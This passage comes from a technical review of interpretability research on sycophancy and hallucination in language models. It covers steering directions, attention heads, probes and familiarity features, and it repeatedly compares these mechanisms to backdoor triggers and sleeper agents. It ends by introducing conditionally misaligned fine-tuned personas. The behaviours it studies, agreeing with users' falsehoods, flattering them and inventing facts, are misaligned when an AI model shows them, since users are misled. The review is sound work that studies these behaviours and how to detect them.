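Sycophancy appears in ordinary chat models, unlike the hostile personas that bad fine-tuning produces. It is fairly easy to measure when the user's opinion concerns a fact. But the word covers several behaviors, and a model may not represent them all in the same way.

### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguish sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. Suppose a user says "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and asks what the model thinks. If the model can do the subtraction but replies "I think 18 − 12 = 5", it is showing sycophantic agreement. If the user had said 6, agreeing would be genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery of the user, such as "You are brilliant", and can accompany a right or a wrong answer.

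If $c$ is the user's claim, $y$ the model's answer and $y^*$ the correct answer, the two kinds of agreement are

$$\text{sycophantic: } y = c \neq y^* \qquad\qquad \text{genuine: } y = c = y^*$$

A model may also repeat a false claim because it doesn't know the claim is false, so the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 samples when no user had offered an opinion. For praise, they introduced the user as a mathematics professor, so that calling the user brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 is clearly excessive.

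### Where the two kinds of agreement part

Vennemeyer and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise at every layer, using arithmetic problems and eight sets of factual statements. They read the activation at the end of the model's response. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity falls to about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovers after layer 30. The direction for praise stays nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Four other models showed a similar pattern.

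Steering with each of the three directions also mostly changes the behavior it represents. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3-30B, steering with the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behavior by 16.6 percentage points and changed neither of the others by more than about 1 point. The effects were less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering with the direction for praise changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and that of another behavior by 7.9.

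These results suggest that the model represents flattering agreement separately from honest agreement, but there is a simpler explanation. Each direction compares one behavior with all the others, including cases where the model disagrees with the user. Suppose the four combinations of a right or wrong user and a right or wrong model are equally common. Let $a$ be half the difference between the mean activations for agreement and disagreement, and let $t$ be half the difference between the means for genuine and sycophantic agreement. The two directions are then

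$$w_{\text{syc}} = \tfrac{4}{3}(a - t), \qquad w_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac{4}{3}(a + t)$$

If $a$ and $t$ are perpendicular, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(w_{\text{syc}}, w_{\text{gen}}) = \frac{|a|^2 - |t|^2}{|a|^2 + |t|^2}$$

$t$ is about 7% as long as $a$ when the similarity is 0.99, and about 93% as long when it is 0.07. These percentages are rough because the published figures combine directions from nine data sets. By layer 25, the difference between a shared truth and a shared falsehood is therefore about as large as the difference between agreement and disagreement. This is unsurprising in activations from the end of the response, because by then the text contains "18 − 12 = 5" twice. $t$ may reflect only that the equation is false, rather than any tendency to please the user.

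The same explanation accounts for the selective steering. Adding $a - t$ pushes the model toward agreement and toward falsehood. Both pushes favor repeating a user's false claim, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement hardly changes. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. A useful control would be to compute a direction from true and false equations with no user in the conversation and check whether it matches $t$.

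The directions also had much weaker effects outside the simple templates. On questions about common misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport, the model agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered this to 45.3%.

### Testing both sides of a topic

Buchan used a different contrast and found that steering was much less selective. He compared Llama-3-8B's activations just before it agreed with a user with those just before it disagreed, on topics ranging from pets to vaccines. In the notation above, the resulting direction is close to $a$ alone, so steering with it should reduce agreement of every kind.

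To test this, he steered the model toward disagreement and gave it both sides of each topic. Agreement on the seven sycophantic topics fell by 89%, from a baseline of 93.2%. Agreement with true statements fell by 14%, from 95.7%, so the model became less likely to affirm that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real. The 95.7% baseline appears to leave out one topic, whether humans lived alongside dinosaurs, on which the unsteered model agreed with the true statement only 55% of the time. Across all the factual topics, agreement with the true side fell by 20%. A test that used only the false sides would have missed this drop, because the model almost never agreed with them even before steering.

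The effect grew smoothly with the steering strength. At a strength of 1, the model still agreed on 33% of the sycophantic items and 78% of the true statements, and at a strength of 2, on 9% and 72%. Buchan also used the lower of the unsteered model's agreement rates with the two sides of a topic to predict how far agreement on that topic would fall. This rate correlated with the drop at 0.88. On 12 new topics, the predicted and actual drops correlated at 0.84.

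Since the two groups started from similar baselines, Buchan concludes that the direction doesn't push equally against all agreement. But agreement rates near 100% can hide large differences in the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". Suppose steering reduces this gap by 5 on every topic. If the gap starts at 2.6, agreement falls from 93% to 8%. If it starts at 7, agreement falls only from 99.9% to 88%. Buchan ran 20 trials per item, too few to distinguish 99.9% from 97%, so a uniform push could have produced much of the contrast. He acknowledges that his predictor may measure how shallow the model's agreement is. Recording the scores for "yes" and "no" would show whether a uniform push explains the whole contrast.

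The model seems to represent the two kinds of agreement differently. Buchan found the main directions of variation within each group and measured their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.15, compared with 0.32 when he split the same activations at random. However, the steering direction lay about equally within both groups. Differences in topic may explain some of the separation, since one group consists mostly of preferences about things like pets and drinks, and the other of scientific and historical facts.

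The two papers are therefore more compatible than they look. Vennemeyer and colleagues used a contrast that includes whether the shared claim is true, so their direction can leave genuine agreement intact, while Buchan's can't because his contrast mostly leaves truth out. They also read activations at different times, one after the answer and the other before it. And a preference like cats over dogs has no correct answer that could separate sycophantic from genuine agreement. Running both contrasts on the same model and questions would test this explanation.

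### The casual friend

Buchan's framing of his questions is the closest thing to a trigger in this research. In the main experiments, he cast the model as a friend and told it to share its "genuine opinion, not a balanced analysis". He then repeated three of the sycophantic topics with a neutral question and with an instruction to give an expert's honest assessment.

| Prompt | Agreement on sycophantic topics | Agreement with true statements | Agreement with true statements after steering |
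|---|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Neutral | 5% | 100% | 70% |
| Expert | 2% | 100% | 93% |

A change in the instructions nearly eliminated the behavior, much as removing a trigger phrase turns off a backdoor. Nobody planted this link on purpose, so in that sense the model learned it naturally. The difference of about 90 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 60 responses per prompt.

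It is less clear what the switch responds to, because the prompts differ in several ways. The casual prompt assigns a role, asks for an opinion and discourages balance. It also introduces each opinion with "I think", whereas the neutral prompt states the opinion and asks whether the model agrees. This is the kind of edit that Karvonen and colleagues filter out of their tests.

Under the neutral prompt, the model declined to say that cats are better than dogs or that dogs are better than cats, so the low rates also don't show that it became more honest. The casual prompt may make the model willing to express preferences at all, after which it goes along with whatever the user prefers. A better comparison would keep the request for an opinion and change only the relationship with the user, for example by replacing the friend with a debating opponent.

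Buchan measured activations only under the casual prompt. He didn't compare the internal states the three prompts produce, look for a feature that distinguishes them, or copy such a state from one prompt to another. The results therefore show that behavior changes sharply between three separate prompts, but not that the model contains a switch. Testing prompts that become friendlier in small steps would show whether the behavior jumps at some point, and projecting their activations onto a casual-minus-neutral direction would show whether the internal state jumps with it.

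Buchan steered under all three prompts, using the direction from the casual one at half the strength of the main experiment. This reduced agreement with true statements most under the neutral prompt. He suggests that the friendly context partly protects factual agreement from steering. This is possible, but the figures come from about 30 responses per prompt on three topics, so a 30-point drop is only about nine responses. A change on a single topic could account for nearly all of it.

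### From the user's opinion to the model's answer

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that models pick up the user's opinion and choose an answer in separate steps. The researchers tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly by itself but got wrong when the user endorsed a wrong option.

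The main difficulty is separating how the model processes the user's opinion from how it ordinarily chooses an answer. The researchers therefore made another version of each question, with no opinion, in which the correct option and the wrong one swap letters. Suppose the original answer is D. The model switches to B in the version with an opinion because the user said B, and in the relabeled version because B is now correct. A component that contributes to both switches helps choose the answer, while one that contributes only to the first probably handles the opinion.

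They then used activation patching to copy the last token's activation from the original question into each of the other versions, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying before layer 17 had almost no effect on the relabeled version. With an opinion in the prompt, copying began to restore the correct answer around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model selects an answer.

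A small set of attention heads in these earlier layers carries information about the user's opinion. Probes on their outputs could identify the answer the user favored but were much worse at identifying the correct one. Switching off a few of these heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In the Mistral and Gemma models, this information was spread over more heads.

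This layout resembles that of Gaperon's French trigger, and the signal is again hard to recognize in the intermediate layers. Chen and colleagues converted the intermediate activations directly into scores for the four answers and found no preference for the user's answer until after layer 16. Similarly, the probes for French did not detect the effect of the Latin phrase.

The heads respond to the meaning of the opinion rather than to a fixed string. Each of three changes to the prompts left eight of the ten most important heads the same: removing the answer options, having the user propose the wrong answer in a second turn, and having the user describe the answer without any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

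This consistency breaks down when the user expresses doubt without proposing an answer, as in "Are you sure?" Only four of the top ten heads were the same, and the correlation between the heads' effects fell to 0.27, compared with at least 0.73 in the other three tests. Several of the heads specific to this kind of doubt encode the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it. Sycophantic agreement alone therefore involves at least two mechanisms.

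### Does the model detect that a user wants agreement?

The heads that Chen and colleagues found detect something like "the user thinks the answer is B", which is different from "the user wants me to agree". People often state an opinion to find out whether it is right, and they can want agreement without stating their opinion directly.

The experiments can't separate these two conditions. The main tests used only wrong opinions, and only questions on which the model gave in, so they included no opinions that the model resisted. They also didn't vary how the user would feel about a correction. A suitable test would include users who say "I believe it's B, but I'd like to know if I'm wrong" and users who attribute B to somebody they distrust. If the heads respond equally in all these cases, they register a proposed answer, and the deference to the user arises elsewhere in the model.

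Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied whether models detect that a user is mistaken. For each attention head in 12 models, Pandey measured how much its output differed between users with wrong and right beliefs, and between false and true statements that no user had endorsed. Depending on the model, 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same in both measurements. When Pandey silenced these shared heads in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while the model's accuracy in judging isolated statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%.

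These heads therefore help the model resist a mistaken user. Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway, and uses the word "knowing" for this in the title. The evidence supports the presence of an error signal that has an effect. But the two lists overlap partly because both come from comparing falsehood with truth. Chen and colleagues similarly object that heads found this way probably reflect truthfulness more than the user's opinion.

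A second result supports the same conclusion. Pandey calls the difference between wrong-opinion and right-opinion prompts a sycophancy direction, but removing it from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 raised sycophantic agreement from 10.5% to 100%. Since removing it made the model agree with every error, the direction is better described as a signal that the user is wrong. This also gives some support to the idea that $t$ represents truth.

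On matters of opinion, many of the same heads are involved, but they write in a direction nearly perpendicular to the error signal. Researchers have found heads that carry the user's opinion and others that help detect the user's mistakes, but none of these studies isolates a representation of the user's wish for agreement.

### What can be read and what can be changed

Buchan describes a gap between readable representations, which can be used to predict a behavior from a model's activations, and writable ones, which can be used to control it. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked two small chat models factual questions, replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" and recorded how often the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

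Probes on the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B separated sycophantic from steadfast conversations with up to 99.6% accuracy. But steering the residual stream against the probe's direction did not make the model more steadfast. Steering the outputs of selected attention heads worked better. The table shows the share of correct answers that the models abandoned.

| Where the researchers steered | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
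|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| MLP outputs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

The random directions, which serve as a control, lowered Llama's rate by 9 points, so its improvement from 51.7% to 44.2% in the residual stream may have little to do with sycophancy. The further drop to 25.0% is better evidence that the selected heads matter.

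These heads attend mostly to the later part of the conversation, including the user's doubt and the model's own apology. The example conversations contain the model's second answer, so a probe could probably achieve high accuracy by recognizing an apology the model had already written. It would then be detecting a result of the behavior, and changing that signal would come too late to prevent the behavior.

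*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, by Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), avoids this problem by reading the residual stream just before the second answer. The researchers challenged models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters in four ways, and the models replaced about 42% of their correct answers with wrong ones. For each question, they compared successful challenges with unsuccessful ones, so the question's difficulty could not explain the result.

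In an early sample of 52 conversations, the resulting direction separated the two outcomes with an AUROC of 0.81 on the conversations it was computed from, but only 0.53, close to chance, on questions left out of the calculation. The direction had 1,536 components, and with so many more components than examples, a direction can separate almost any two groups it is computed from. With all the data, the best AUROCs were 0.58 and 0.55 in the two models, well below the 0.70 minimum the researchers had set in advance for a usable direction. A direction for whether the user had challenged the model at all had an AUROC of 1.000.

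The models therefore represent the challenge clearly, but the residual stream shows little sign of whether they will give in, which makes detecting pressure from a user much easier than predicting its effect. A direction that predicts giving in might still exist in larger models or in the attention heads. The kind of pressure that changes more answers also depends on the model. "Are you sure?" changed more answers than an emotional appeal in Qwen (50% compared with 38%), but the emotional appeal changed more in Llama (52% compared with 38%).

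Buchan offers two possible explanations for the gap. The distinction may exist in a few attention heads and become blurred when the residual stream adds their outputs together. Or a small push may have different consequences as the model writes one token after another. The success of interventions on heads favors the first explanation, but it is not a full test. Chen and colleagues report accuracy only when the user is wrong or silent, so it is unclear whether switching off their heads would also stop the model from accepting a correct suggestion, a side effect Buchan found in his own steering.

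### Skeptical characters

Researchers can also reduce sycophancy without finding a sycophancy direction. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used character directions from the library Lu and colleagues built for the Assistant Axis. Each direction is the difference between a model playing a character and the same model behaving normally. They compared these with a direction made from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

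In the test, a user expresses a philosophical view and offers the model two options, one of which matches that view. The researchers measured how much steering reduces the log-probability of the matching option relative to the other. Steering toward a Skeptic, a Judge or a Devil's Advocate produced on average 68% of the targeted direction's reduction in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. In a small test with 16 factual claims, half true and half false, Qwen still gave the correct fact every time when steered toward the Skeptic or the Judge.

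The character directions are nearly perpendicular to the targeted one, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. Perpendicular changes can still have the same effect on sycophancy. For example, if a model's preference for agreeing is the sum of two components of its activation, lowering either component by 1 lowers the preference by 1. Finding one direction that controls sycophancy therefore doesn't show that it is the only one.

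The evidence is stronger for Gemma than for Qwen. In Gemma, random vectors of the same strength hardly changed sycophancy. In Qwen, they lowered the log-probability measure by 0.76 on average, compared with 1.70 to 2.27 for the three characters. The effects of the random vectors also varied so much that the characters were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. Part of the effect in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

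A character's name also doesn't reliably predict how steering toward it will affect sycophancy. Steering toward a Peacekeeper or a Collaborator did not reliably make Gemma more sycophantic. A Scientist direction reduced sycophancy in both models, but only when Gemma was steered toward the Scientist and Qwen away from it. These results show that sycophancy is sensitive to persona, but they don't support a simple scale from agreeable characters to critical ones.

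### Sycophancy on the six properties

It is unclear when the model components involved in sycophancy first appear. Pandey compared two releases of Llama with 70 billion parameters that share base weights but differ in later training. The newer release is about ten times less sycophantic, yet the heads that matter for sycophancy are largely the same ones that detect false statements. When Pandey trained two smaller models against sycophancy, it fell by 93% in one and 46% in the other, while the error signal remained about as easy to read. Later training can evidently change how a model uses a representation without removing it.

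| Property | Judgment on sycophancy | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Good for a stated opinion or a challenge; poor for agreement directions that ignore truth | Few tests with users who are right or who would welcome correction |
| Shape of the response | Behavior changes smoothly with steering but sharply between three prompts | No internal measurements between the casual and neutral prompts |
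| Kind of condition | Mostly meaning, including opinions in different words; varies with the model and the kind of pressure | The casual prompt changes several things at once |
| Separation of detection from behavior | Clear for stated opinions, where separate heads carry the opinion and choose the answer | No isolated detector for a user who wants agreement |
| Causal role | Certain heads have strong effects; directions in the residual stream give mixed results | Side effects on genuine agreement, and random controls that also work |
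| Prior existence | Arises without planting; an error signal survives training that reduces the behavior | Little evidence on when the opinion heads acquired their role |

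## Hallucination

A model hallucinates when it states something false or unsupported as fact, such as a birthplace for an athlete who doesn't exist. It may do this because it has a general tendency to fabricate, which a hallucination direction should capture, or because it handles one particular question badly, answering when it should have admitted ignorance. A model could often make the second mistake without having much of the general tendency.

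### Steering a model to fabricate

Izawa and colleagues extracted a hallucination direction from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in the same way as their direction for evil, using paired instructions that encourage or discourage fabrication. Adding the direction makes both models fabricate more. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for fabrication and for coherence. While coherence stayed at 80 or above, the highest average fabrication score that steering reached was 69.0 in Qwen and 56.3 in Llama. Both scores may understate the direction's effect because answers without hallucinations also get higher coherence ratings, so an articulate answer full of invented facts could lose points for coherence.

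The hallucination direction is only partly specific to hallucination, since the same three attention heads contribute most to every trait. But in Qwen, steering toward hallucination works best at attention layer 19, compared with layer 20 for every other trait. Hallucination was also the only trait for which steering lowered scores on a general knowledge test by more than 0.5%. This makes sense if the direction affects the factual accuracy of answers as well as their tone.

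It is less clear that the direction plays any part in ordinary hallucinations. Many of these occur because the model lacks the facts, whereas a model instructed to fabricate can do so whether or not it has them. The direction may therefore represent deliberate invention. Measuring its strength on ordinary hallucinations and on correct answers, under the same neutral prompt, would show whether ordinary hallucinations have much in common with deliberate invention.

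### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the decision on a single question. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers discarded everything in between. They then applied SAEs to the residual stream at the last token of each name and gave every feature a separation score,

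$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f$ is the share of known or unknown names on which the feature is active. For features that mark unknown names, they reversed the sign. Finally, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of name, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low.

The features that best distinguished known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one known-name feature is active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. An unknown-name feature is active on the invented player Wilson Brown, on "20 Angry Men" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often.

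The misspelling shows that this detector can be quite sensitive to the exact string, as a backdoor's detector can be. But a backdoor usually has one or a few triggers, while a known-name feature responds to many names whose only connection is that the model has learned about them.

Both features affect the chat model's behavior, even though the SAEs came from the base model. Adding the unknown-name feature made the smaller model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The vectors added in these steering tests were about twice as long as the activation itself. Ablation is better evidence because it doesn't require adding such a large vector. When the researchers removed the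 unknown-name direction from everything the model writes to the residual stream, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also affect how the model recalls facts. In later layers, certain attention heads copy facts about a name to the position where the model writes its answer. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the unknown-name feature reduces their attention even to a known name. The features therefore act before both the refusal and the recall of facts.

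### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

Researchers have traced a more complete circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's chat models. The model declines to answer by default because the user-assistant conversation format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.

Suppose a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name activates features for unfamiliar names, which add to the activation of the "can't answer" features. Sports features push the model toward naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them, and the model outputs an apology. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate features for a known name or a known answer. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball".

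The researchers tested this account by strengthening or weakening groups of features.

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | None | Declines to answer |
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen known-answer features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | None | "Basketball" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Weaken known-answer features | Sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" |
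| Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen unfamiliar-name features | Doesn't decline |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | None | Names a famous paper that he didn't write |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weaken known-answer features | Eventually declines |

Most of these results fit the account, but strengthening the unfamiliar-name features should have made the model decline the question about Jordan, and it did not. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activations to have interesting effects. The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

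The case of Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, is the only natural hallucination in the table. Several known-name features were active on his name, though more weakly than on Jordan's. The model seems to have learned his name well enough to suppress its default refusal, but not which papers he had written.

As with a planted backdoor, a detector responds to the prompt before the model produces the behavior, and changing the detector changes the behavior. But this detector usually switches off a refusal. In a chat model of this kind, an unfamiliar name alone leads to an honest answer, and hallucination occurs when a name seems familiar but the model lacks the relevant fact.

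Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the conversation format, the same model continued with "Pickleball". Refusal therefore depends on both an unfamiliar name and the conversation format, much as the sleeper agent's insecure code depends on both the year and a request for code.

### Whether familiarity is graded

Ferrando and colleagues' method couldn't detect partial familiarity, because they discarded the in-between names and used JumpReLU SAEs, which set weak activations to zero. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested for it in 12 newer models. He sorted 1,200 Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians into ten groups by Wikipedia page views, and added 240 invented names. In each model, he trained a probe to distinguish the three most popular groups from the invented names at the last token of the question,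 before the model answered. He measured how closely the probe's score followed page views among the real names, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Model | Training on Polish | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | Central to its training | 0.57 |
| PLLuM 8B | Added to Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 (0.19 before) |
| PLLuM 12B | Added to Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.28 (0.10 before) |
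| Qwen3 14B | No special emphasis | 0.11 |
| Gemma 4 12B | No special emphasis | 0.09 |

The two PLLuM models are the most informative because their scores followed popularity more closely after further training on Polish text. In Gemma and Qwen, the probe still separated real names from invented ones but hardly distinguished famous names from obscure ones.

The probes may partly detect how plausible a name looks. In Brzezinka's earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a measure of how widely activity spreads across a model's neurons separated obscure real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82. A measure of familiarity alone should score near 0.5 on this comparison, unless the models had some slight knowledge of the obscure names. The same measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, so plausibility can't explain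 all the signal.

Brzezinka concludes that familiarity is graded, but the correlations don't rule out an on/off state. The average score would also rise smoothly with popularity if familiarity were strictly on or off but more often on for popular names. If it were on for exactly the more popular half of the names, the rank correlation would be about 0.87, far higher than any value in the table. Plotting the scores of names with middling popularity would be more informative, since two separate clusters would suggest an on/off state and a single broad spread would suggest a graded one.

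The Karpathy example is more direct evidence that familiarity is graded, since the known-name features had an intermediate strength on a single name. In a similar question about a lesser-known researcher, the effect also grew as these features were strengthened. These are only two cases, but they are hard to explain if familiarity is strictly on or off.

### Familiarity and the decision to refuse

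Gemma 4 12B was the only one of Brzezinka's models that refused questions without any intervention. It refused to answer about seven of 42 well-known athletes, mostly those that seemed least familiar based on its activations (AUROC 0.955). Subtracting a familiarity direction at a single layer raised the refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and adding it lowered the rate for unknown names from 73% to zero. Familiarity therefore has a causal role in refusal in this newer model too.

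Familiarity doesn't fully determine whether the model refuses. Among unfamiliar names, the familiarity score hardly predicted which questions the model would refuse, with an AUROC of about 0.6, but activations in later layers predicted this well. The model seems to represent familiarity first and the choice to refuse later. Qwen3 14B also distinguishes real names from invented ones, yet it answered nearly every question, and only 16% of its answers about the most popular group were correct. Its training apparently never taught it to use this distinction to decide when to refuse.

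Brzezinka also replaced the Polish question with an English one and left the name unchanged. A probe trained in one language kept 96% to 101% of its accuracy in the other. When he tested the probe on names outside its training data, it kept at least 98% in the Bielik models but only 74% to 93% in the two Gemma models. The signal depends much more on the name than on the wording of the question, at least in the Polish models.

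### Wrong answers about familiar subjects

A detector of unfamiliar names can't catch every hallucination. A model asked where Barack Obama was born might say Chicago, because the two names often occur together in its training data. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination is closer to a blind guess, such as making up a birthplace for someone the model knows nothing about.

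To separate associated from unassociated hallucinations, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They counted a wrong answer as associated if the change was greater than the average for correct answers. In Llama 3 8B, this gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations.

Methods that detect hallucinations from internal signals worked well on unassociated hallucinations, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93, but reached only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. Refusal training had a similar limit, as the model learned to refuse 82% of unassociated cases but only 33% of associated ones. For the most popular subjects, 14% of all answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated, so detectors would perform poorly on about three in ten of these errors.

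This sorting somewhat favors the researchers' conclusion, because it selects associated hallucinations for their resemblance to correct answers. But corrupting the representation of the subject, or of the last token, also affected associated hallucinations and correct answers in much the same way. The sorting didn't use either of these effects, so they are better evidence that the model produces both kinds of answer through the same recall process.

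The Bielik study shows the same gap between recognizing a name and knowing facts about it. Even the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, distinguished famous athletes from invented ones, but it gave correct answers for none of the 42 famous athletes. The 11-billion-parameter model gave correct answers for 19 of them. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that, measured just before a chat model responds, predicts wrong answers more directly. In ordinary text, this feature is active on phrases about missing information, such as "remains under investigation". Its AUROC was only 0.73, so it did not clearly signal uncertainty before many of the wrong answers.

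### Neurons tied to wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for individual neurons, the components inside each MLP, that are associated with hallucination. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly, with no "I don't know" responses. They then trained a sparse linear classifier on how much each neuron contributed as the model generated its answer. They called the neurons with positive weights, fewer than one in 1,000, "H-Neurons".

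In six models, classifiers using these neurons identified wrong trivia answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, accuracy was above 85% in four models but only 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing. The trivia classifiers also worked on the corresponding base models, so chat training didn't create the signal.

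Amplifying the neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response is false or unsafe. If so, hallucination and sycophancy share a tendency that is closer to a trait than to a detector of unfamiliar names. However, some models' compliance fell at intermediate amplification strengths, and the researchers think that strong amplification may push activations outside their normal range.

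Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two models with 4 billion parameters each. The neurons again predicted wrong answers, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.97 depending on the model and the questions. But the neurons were largely interchangeable. Of the 22 chosen in three versions of the search in Gemma 3, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that had not been chosen. The classifier's sparsity penalty favors picking only one of several neurons that carry nearly the same information. No neuron was chosen for all three sets of questions.

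Cavus and colleagues also report a small but statistically significant causal effect. Suppressing nine neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. If the nine neurons caused hallucinations, suppressing them should have made answers more accurate. In a medical version of Gemma, suppressing the chosen neurons changed accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons changed it by 1.8 points in the other direction. The experiment didn't measure over-compliance, so it doesn't rule that out, but it gives little reason to think these neurons produce false answers.

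They also counted refusals as incorrect, so their "hallucinated" examples may include questions on which the model admitted it didn't know the answer. A classifier trained on these examples could learn to detect when the model lacks knowledge, whether or not it fabricates an answer.

### Flagging inventions as they appear

The known-name features respond to a user's question, but a model can also invent names in the middle of a long answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Another language model labeled the training examples using web search. A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the best uncertainty-based method. Training a small LoRA add-on along with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90.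 *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) claims that nonlinear probes work better than linear ones, so a single direction may not capture the whole signal.

The probes also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUROC within 0.04 of the result on the model's own text. In this test, the probed model receives only the text, with no information about how it was generated. The probes may therefore detect unfamiliar names, much as the features in Gemma 2 do, rather than signs that the model is about to fabricate. Text from larger models was harder to check, which fits this explanation because some real names that are familiar to a larger model are unfamiliar to a smaller one. But the probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, which contain no invented names, so they probably measure more than familiarity.

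The probes are not reliable enough to prevent hallucinations in practice. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine items, the better probe caught 72% of invented ones. Obeso and colleagues made models stop and say they didn't know whenever the probe's score was too high, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers. Some of the errors may come from the labels, since the web-search method used to produce them missed 19% of the mistakes that the researchers deliberately inserted. The probes also aren't designed to detect false statements that connect two real names, such as Obama and Chicago.

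### Hallucination on the six properties

Most of these judgments concern familiarity and the decision to answer. The hallucination direction has a causal effect when researchers add it to the activations, but its other properties are largely untested.

| Property | Judgment on hallucination | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Good for famous names against invented ones; poor for wrong answers about familiar subjects | Few systematic tests with misspellings and other near-misses |
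| Shape of the response | Rises with popularity on average in some models and is nearly flat in others; intermediate in at least one case | Whether scores for individual names form two clusters or a broad spread |
| Kind of condition | Familiarity, shared by many unrelated names, although small changes to a name can matter | How much of the signal reflects the plausibility of a name |
| Separation of detection from behavior | Clear: familiarity comes before refusal, and a model can detect it without refusing | How the decision forms in the later layers |
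| Causal role | Familiarity directions strongly affect refusal; hallucination neurons have small or inconsistent effects on accuracy | Steering often needs unnaturally large changes |
| Prior existence | Familiarity features exist in base models, and chat training seems to connect them to refusal | Measurements of the connection as it forms during training |

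## Fine-tuned personas that appear only in certain contexts

Some fine-tuned models show conditional misalignment, meaning they take on a hostile persona only when the prompt resembles their bad training data and otherwise behave normally. This depends on a cue, as a backdoor does, but usually nobody chose the cue. When the cue is present, the model's answers change on many unrelated subjects, as in other cases of emergent misalignment. These models are a good test of whether a trigger can work just by switching on a persona.

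### Poisonous fish and insecure code

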